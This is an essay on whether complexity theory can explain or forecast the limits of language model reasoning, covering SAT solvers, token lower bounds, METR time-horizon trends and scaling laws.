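- The theorem gives a better guarantee when there is more noise, but software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.
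- The noise changes each number independently, while real entries may depend on one another. In a test problem called PILOT4, random changes of 0.1% made the original solution violate one constraint by 150% on average.

These objections concern the theorem's use as an explanation, not the theorem itself. Bach and colleagues propose what they call by-the-book analysis, in which observation comes before the mathematics. They read source code and manuals and interviewed developers of linear programming software. They found, for example, that the software accepts solutions that slightly violate a limit. They then built a mathematical model that includes such features and proved that a simplex method of this kind runs in expected polynomial time. Someone who wanted to explain a language model could also try starting with observation, but no manual describes the methods the model learned in training.

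### Solvers that beat the worst case

Programs that solve logical formulas show a wider gap. The leading kind uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). It guesses a value for a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that records the cause, so it doesn't repeat the mistake. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, yet these solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware and software checking that have millions of variables, as Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*.

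When a formula has no solution, the solver's run amounts to a proof of this in a simple logical system called resolution. If every such proof is long, the solver must be slow. This explains why solvers fail on formulas encoding the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole among n holes. As Singh and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why solvers succeed on so many industrial formulas. Likewise, lower bounds on reasoning tokens can show that a model must fail within a certain budget, but never that it will succeed.

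In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured how solving time grows on industrial problems, which few people had done systematically. They took 766 problems from a hardware-checking competition and asked whether each design could go wrong within K steps, for every K from 1 to 100, which gave 76,600 formulas. They ran a modern solver with some optional features turned off and fitted a curve to the solving times for each family of 100 formulas.

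| Growth of solving time with K | Families |
|---|---|
| Linear | 333 |
| Faster than linear but polynomial | 268 |
| Exponential | 148 |
| Unclear | 17 |

No obvious property of the formulas separates the fast families from the slow ones. One older explanation uses treewidth, which measures how close a formula's structure is to a tree. Methods that exploit treewidth would take linear time on all the families, so treewidth can't explain why this solver is slow on some of them. Another explanation is that the variables form loosely connected clusters, but both the linear and the exponential families have these.

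A new measure, the proofdoor, does separate them. It splits a formula into chunks and, after each chunk, summarizes what the formula so far implies for the rest. Singh and colleagues proved that if the summaries stay short and the chunks are simple enough, a short proof exists and an idealized solver that always makes the right guesses can find it in polynomial time. The summaries are much like the information that crosses a cut in the lower bounds for reasoning tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that on the linear families, the solver they tested usually built up small summaries, one after another. On the exponential families, the summaries they sampled grew exponentially. When they scrambled formulas from linear families, the summaries got larger and the solver slowed down.

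This is progress, but only a partial explanation. Deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard, so nobody can use the measure to predict solving time quickly. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) considers it likely that no single explanation covers all industrial formulas. SAT solvers are also much easier to analyse than language models. The solvers' source code is public, each step has a fixed meaning, and a correct solver never gives a wrong answer, so only the running time is in doubt.

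People can sometimes solve a single instance of a problem without a theory of how the work grows with size. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a travelling salesman problem with 24,978 places in Sweden. Bellman's method would take a number of steps more than 7,500 digits long. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a very good route, 855,597 units long. By June, other researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they raised this limit to the length of Helsgaun's route, which proved it optimal. The whole computation took about 85 years of processor time, and it didn't predict how long the next such problem would take. Checking a language model's answer similarly gives assurance about that answer without predicting how the model will do on other problems.

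### What a comparable theory would deliver

Several existing results cover part of what complexity analysis provides, but each leaves out something important.

| A comparable theory would give | Nearest existing result | What that result lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A number of tokens that is always enough | Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that about t tokens can imitate t steps of a Turing machine | It assumes ideal weights |
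| A minimum number of tokens | Lower bounds by Tomlinson and colleagues and by Amiri and colleagues | They cover idealized machines that must solve every instance |
| Accuracy at each problem size | Laber and colleagues' exponential curves | They come from measurements, not from a derivation |
| The token budget for a given accuracy | Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' random-walk formula | It gives no way to work out its inputs for a new problem |
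| Results that carry over to other models | The order of difficulty measured by Wu and colleagues | It ranks problems without giving token counts |

### Three positions

One response is that the theory is already being developed, starting with lower bounds and learning theory. Tomlinson and colleagues offer their bounds as a tool for analysing how long reasoning has to be. They also proved a general way to convert classical algorithms into token counts. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps with s cells of extra memory, their restricted machine can solve it with on the order of t·max(n, s) tokens. Many known algorithms therefore already give upper bounds, though often loose ones. The simplex method is also a reason for patience, since 29 years passed between the exponential examples and smoothed analysis. The weak point in this response is the step from what some transformer can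 do to what a trained one does. The learning results address that step, but mostly for networks that learn one task from random weights.

Wu and colleagues take a second view, that the analogy with time complexity is mistaken and researchers have to measure difficulty directly. Direct measurement has the advantage of applying to the models people actually use. They also used their measurements to train a small Qwen model on easy problems first and harder ones later. The model averaged 48.3% on two kinds of problem left out of the training, compared with 41.7% with random ordering and 46.3% before this training. With three runs and a spread of about five points, the gain over the original model could easily be chance.

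Their data suggest that the analogy is at least partly right. They tried to reproduce each model's ranking of the twelve problems by combining three other rankings, based on the length of the correct answer, the memory an ordinary algorithm uses, and its running time. The best combinations gave roughly half the weight to answer length, 23% to 51% to memory, and at most 20% to time. With so few problems these weights are rough, but they suggest that memory, which is also a classical measure of complexity, may be part of the explanation. A larger problem is that measurements guarantee nothing beyond the sizes tested, and someone has to repeat them for each new model.

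The third position is to analyse only the systems that people build around models. Meyerson and Qiu treat the inside of a model as opaque, so their method needs no theory of it. In one of their examples, a design has k blocks, and each rewrite of a block has a 50% chance of being right. If the model rewrites the whole design every time, it needs 2ᵏ attempts on average to get every block right at once. If it can work on one block at a time and find out when that block is right, it needs 2k block rewrites on average. For 20 blocks, that is about a million rewrites of the whole design compared with 40 single-block rewrites.

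Meyerson and Qiu consider the objection that engineers could test designs and keep the most efficient one. They reply that efficiency gains found this way at one size often don't carry over to larger problems. This is a good argument for their kind of analysis and against relying on measurement alone. But their example assumes the 50% figure, which someone would have to measure or derive for a real model.

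The positions are partly compatible because they concern different quantities, namely the tokens a problem requires, the accuracy of a particular model, and the number of calls a program makes. They disagree about whether anyone can describe what training produces simply enough to prove things about it. For the simplex method, Bach and colleagues could take such a description from source code and manuals. For a language model, researchers would first have to work it out from the weights or the model's behaviour, and experience with SAT solvers suggests that even a complete and readable program might not be enough for such proofs.

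## What can be forecast about the limits of model reasoning?

People who forecast what models will or won't be able to do have no theory to derive their claims from. Some instead apply a limit from complexity theory directly to models, and others fit a curve to past progress and extend it.

### Can a model do more work than one forward pass?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more steps than one forward pass performs. A forward pass over N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes on the order of N²·d operations, whatever the text is about. The three-billion-parameter Llama model they measured performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. Their theorem is that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate",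 and so will any agent built on it.

Sikka and Sikka's argument, which relies on the time hierarchy theorem, is sound for a model that has to answer in a single token. But a reasoning model runs a new pass for each token, and the theorem doesn't limit a machine that can keep running. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that some transformer can imitate n³ steps of a Turing machine with about n³ tokens.

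The paper briefly discusses reasoning models and expresses doubt that they escape the limit. One reason given is that each token still comes from a pass with the same limited amount of computation, and a single step of the task may need more than that. But an algorithm divides the work into steps small enough for the machine. For example, a Turing machine does very little in each step and can still carry out any computation.

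Their other reason is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is a real constraint, but it depends on the sizes of the task and the budget. The schoolbook method multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices with 8,000 multiplications, which would take 80,000 tokens at ten tokens each. Two 100 × 100 matrices would take ten million tokens, which would not fit in a context window of one million.

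Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model can. A chain of thought already has this structure, since it is produced by running one network many times.

Some of their examples need no more arithmetic than one pass performs. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has a length N of at least 2n² tokens. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps of the multiplication. Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of n, which no computer can do quickly because the list is exponentially long. But they treat counting these strings as equally hard, and the count is simply nᵏ.

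Limited depth is a more serious obstacle for a single pass. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proof about applying L functions one after another, such as looking up a person's birthplace in one list and that town's river in the next. For any fixed L, a transformer with L layers can do this in one pass only if its width grows as a power of the length of the text. The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture. A model can avoid this limit by writing down each intermediate result.

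Sikka and Sikka also conclude that one agent generally can't check another's work on such tasks. Their example is checking a claim that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by brute force means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. They rule out bounds and heuristics in advance, but Bellman's method solves the same instance in about 420 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. A model that can run code can therefore check the claim by writing a program that uses Bellman's method.

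Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding it. To test whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, one can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. Each test takes about 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, so ten tests of a 1,000 × 1,000 product take 30 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product passes all ten less than once in a thousand times.

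### Limits that apply to every system

Some limits hold for all computers, so tokens and tools can't remove them. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. Then a program D could take the code of any program, use H to determine whether that program stops when given its own code, and do the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop exactly when H's output is that it won't. So H can't exist, however much time it is allowed. Problems like this, which no algorithm can solve on every input, are called undecidable.

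If P and NP differ, NP-hardness limits worst-case speed equally for a model, a program or a combination of the two. The proven lower bounds on reasoning tokens are milder because they grow roughly in proportion to the input. At GPT-6.2 Astra's listed price of $40 per million output tokens, one token for each of 100,000 items costs only $4.

These limits rarely determine whether a model can do a useful task, because they apply to methods that must solve every possible instance, and a user needs to solve only particular ones. Programmers routinely prove that their own programs stop. SAT solvers handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. An airline that needs a crew schedule can accept one that costs 1% more than the best. People and ordinary software face the same limits, so work they already do regularly can't be impossible for computational reasons alone.

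Forecasts that rest on unproved conjectures can also fail because the conjecture is false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis supported many claims about how slow any algorithm for certain problems must be. OpenAI refuted it, so anyone who had cited it as a firm limit was wrong.

### What the 2026 proofs test

Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns approximate answers to problems such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A 1995 algorithm for this problem always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better on every network is NP-hard, a limit that also applies to AI systems.

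In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The Riemann hypothesis also shows how little undecidability reveals about a single question. Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to an inequality that must hold for every whole number n:

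σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program could test each n in turn and stop at the first one that violates the inequality, so the hypothesis is true exactly if that program never stops. No general method can decide whether any given program stops, but the proof settles the question for this one.

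Searching for proofs is also hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-hard. Even if each of the 76,000 lines offered only two choices, the number of candidates in a brute-force search would have nearly 23,000 digits. Anyone forecasting the difficulty from that count would have judged the proof impossible to find.

The proofs count strongly against forecasts that models can't do long, difficult reasoning. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because Lean rejects every incorrect proof, so a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. A list of solved problems also doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts. Complexity theory didn't predict which problems models would solve, or when.

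### How fast the time horizon has grown

Trend forecasts don't need to explain how a model reasons. The best-known one extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. By November 2026, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The estimate depends on the tasks and on the starting date. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made recent growth look faster. The last column below starts from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes. It shows when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours at each of the newer growth rates.

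| Models in the fit | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Horizon of one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The dates differ by 17 months, although they come from the same kind of curve. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from early 2026, describes a forecast of this kind that went wrong. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and chose a median of 24 hours, which soon looked much too low.

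Measurements of the strongest models are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence of where it would start to fail. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

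Adding long tasks helps only if their estimated lengths are accurate. In the larger suite, METR timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, the measured horizons of the newest models are also too high, and horizons appear to be growing faster than they are.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So rapid progress in coding doesn't automatically carry over to tasks that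 require judgment.

### The shape of the curve

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown. Because the two curves look alike early on, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously, and a good exponential fit is not evidence against a ceiling.

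The horizon could also grow faster than exponentially. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. If each takes only 5% less time, this happens after 80 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, it never happens. A few noisy measurements can't distinguish these cases. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that in one prominent forecasting model, a parameter of this kind can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

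Other measures of capability also leave it unclear whether a faster trend will last. Epoch AI, a research group, examined four measures and found that progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. A straight line best fit progress on the fourth, perhaps because recent training hasn't focused on its setting, which allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools.

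In a forum comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist examines each company's progress separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's general index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the lead may have passed from one to the other without progress at the frontier accelerating twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups, as nostalgebraist suspects, they don't imply that a third is coming.

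### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

A time horizon measured on benchmark tasks may be much longer than the tasks a company can safely hand to a model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use models. The task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on general capability scores were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

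Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a codebase. Naam notes that an expert on the codebase might be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap. The longer estimates also extend to newer models a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on Epoch's index doubles the 80% horizon. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from this conversion rather than from the benchmark tasks.

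Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend. But OpenAI's own success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so the odds of success rose 2.9-fold. On METR's log-logistic curve, this means the 50% horizon grew 2.9-fold if β, the steepness of the curve, is 1 and 5.7-fold if β is 0.6. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months, which falls between these two estimates.

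OpenAI's figures are compatible with METR's growth rate at 50% success, even though the level is lower. They are also compatible with slow growth at 80% success, if models improved less on short tasks than on long ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since staff who trust a model more may give it harder work of the same nominal length.

Epoch AI's staff ran a similar test, giving six models real tasks from Epoch's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its capability index. A forecast about automating jobs therefore needs evidence from those jobs as well as from a benchmark.

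### Scaling laws are fitted curves too

Before training a large model, developers can forecast how well it will predict text. They train a series of smaller models and fit a curve to their loss, the same quantity as the logarithm of perplexity. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training. E is the loss that would remain however large C became, and A and α set how quickly the rest shrinks. All three constants come from measurements.

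Suppose the loss is 0.4 above the floor E and α is 0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies that gap by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 0.043. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only about 0.039. If computation grows by a steady percentage each year and nothing else changes, the loss should fall a little more slowly each year.

A scaling law fitted to one year's methods would not account for later improvements in data and model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold.

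*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines, meeting in February 2026, to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

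A forecaster who extended the trend line from 2022 to 2025 would have been badly wrong, and so were the people who took slow progress as a sign that scaling had ended. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines that scaling was dead, which the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to support.

The new trend is no safer to extrapolate. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. If that is right, much of the drop came from catching up, and the decline should slow once the backlog runs out.

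Measurement may also explain some of the contrast between progress before and after 2026. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If a new method splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. Such a change would hide earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

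### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss wouldn't be enough to predict what the model could do. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Nobody had known in advance that they would begin at that loss. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the recent rate, or almost three years at the earlier rate.

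Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
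| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored lower than either reasoning model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. In METR's tests on the larger task suite, the time horizon was about five minutes for GPT-4o and about two hours for o3, a 24-fold difference at almost the same loss.

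Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the loss floor E for OpenAI's code. Improvements in loss must get smaller as a model approaches that floor, but he expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability. A flattening loss curve would therefore be poor evidence that reasoning had reached a limit.

### What a forecaster can claim

A negative forecast can be firm if it specifies the problem, the kind of machine and the resource limit. If P and NP differ, no system will solve every instance of subset sum in polynomial time. No hard-attention transformer capped at 1,000 reasoning tokens will compute the parity of strings of every length. Neither claim implies that a model with a Python interpreter will fail on a company's scheduling problem next year. Forecasting that would require test results on similar scheduling problems of several sizes, with the tools the company intends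 to use.

A model's failure at eight disks in the 2025 puzzle tests shows a limit of that model under those conditions. Extending that limit to its successors is a mistake because it assumes that performance won't improve, just as extending METR's trend assumes that improvement will continue at the same rate.

Trends can support short-range forecasts of the quantity they measure. An error in the current horizon affects these forecasts less than an error in the growth rate. If today's true horizon is half the estimate, the forecast date slips by one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the recent rate. If each doubling takes two months longer than expected, a forecast that needs five doublings slips by ten months, and one that needs ten doublings slips by 20 months.

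Long-range positive forecasts are also hard to interpret because it is unclear what the measure means for real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa notes that a three-year horizon could mean doing a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback or doing it alone, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two. A 50% success rate may be plenty for finding a proof that Lean can check, but some work that is hard to check is worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

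Without a theory, a forecaster can still make a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Cotra named a task suite, a success rate, a number of hours and a date, so the error was clear within months. Claims that models will "never really reason", or will soon do "any intellectual task", include no such numbers, so no measurement could show how far off they were.
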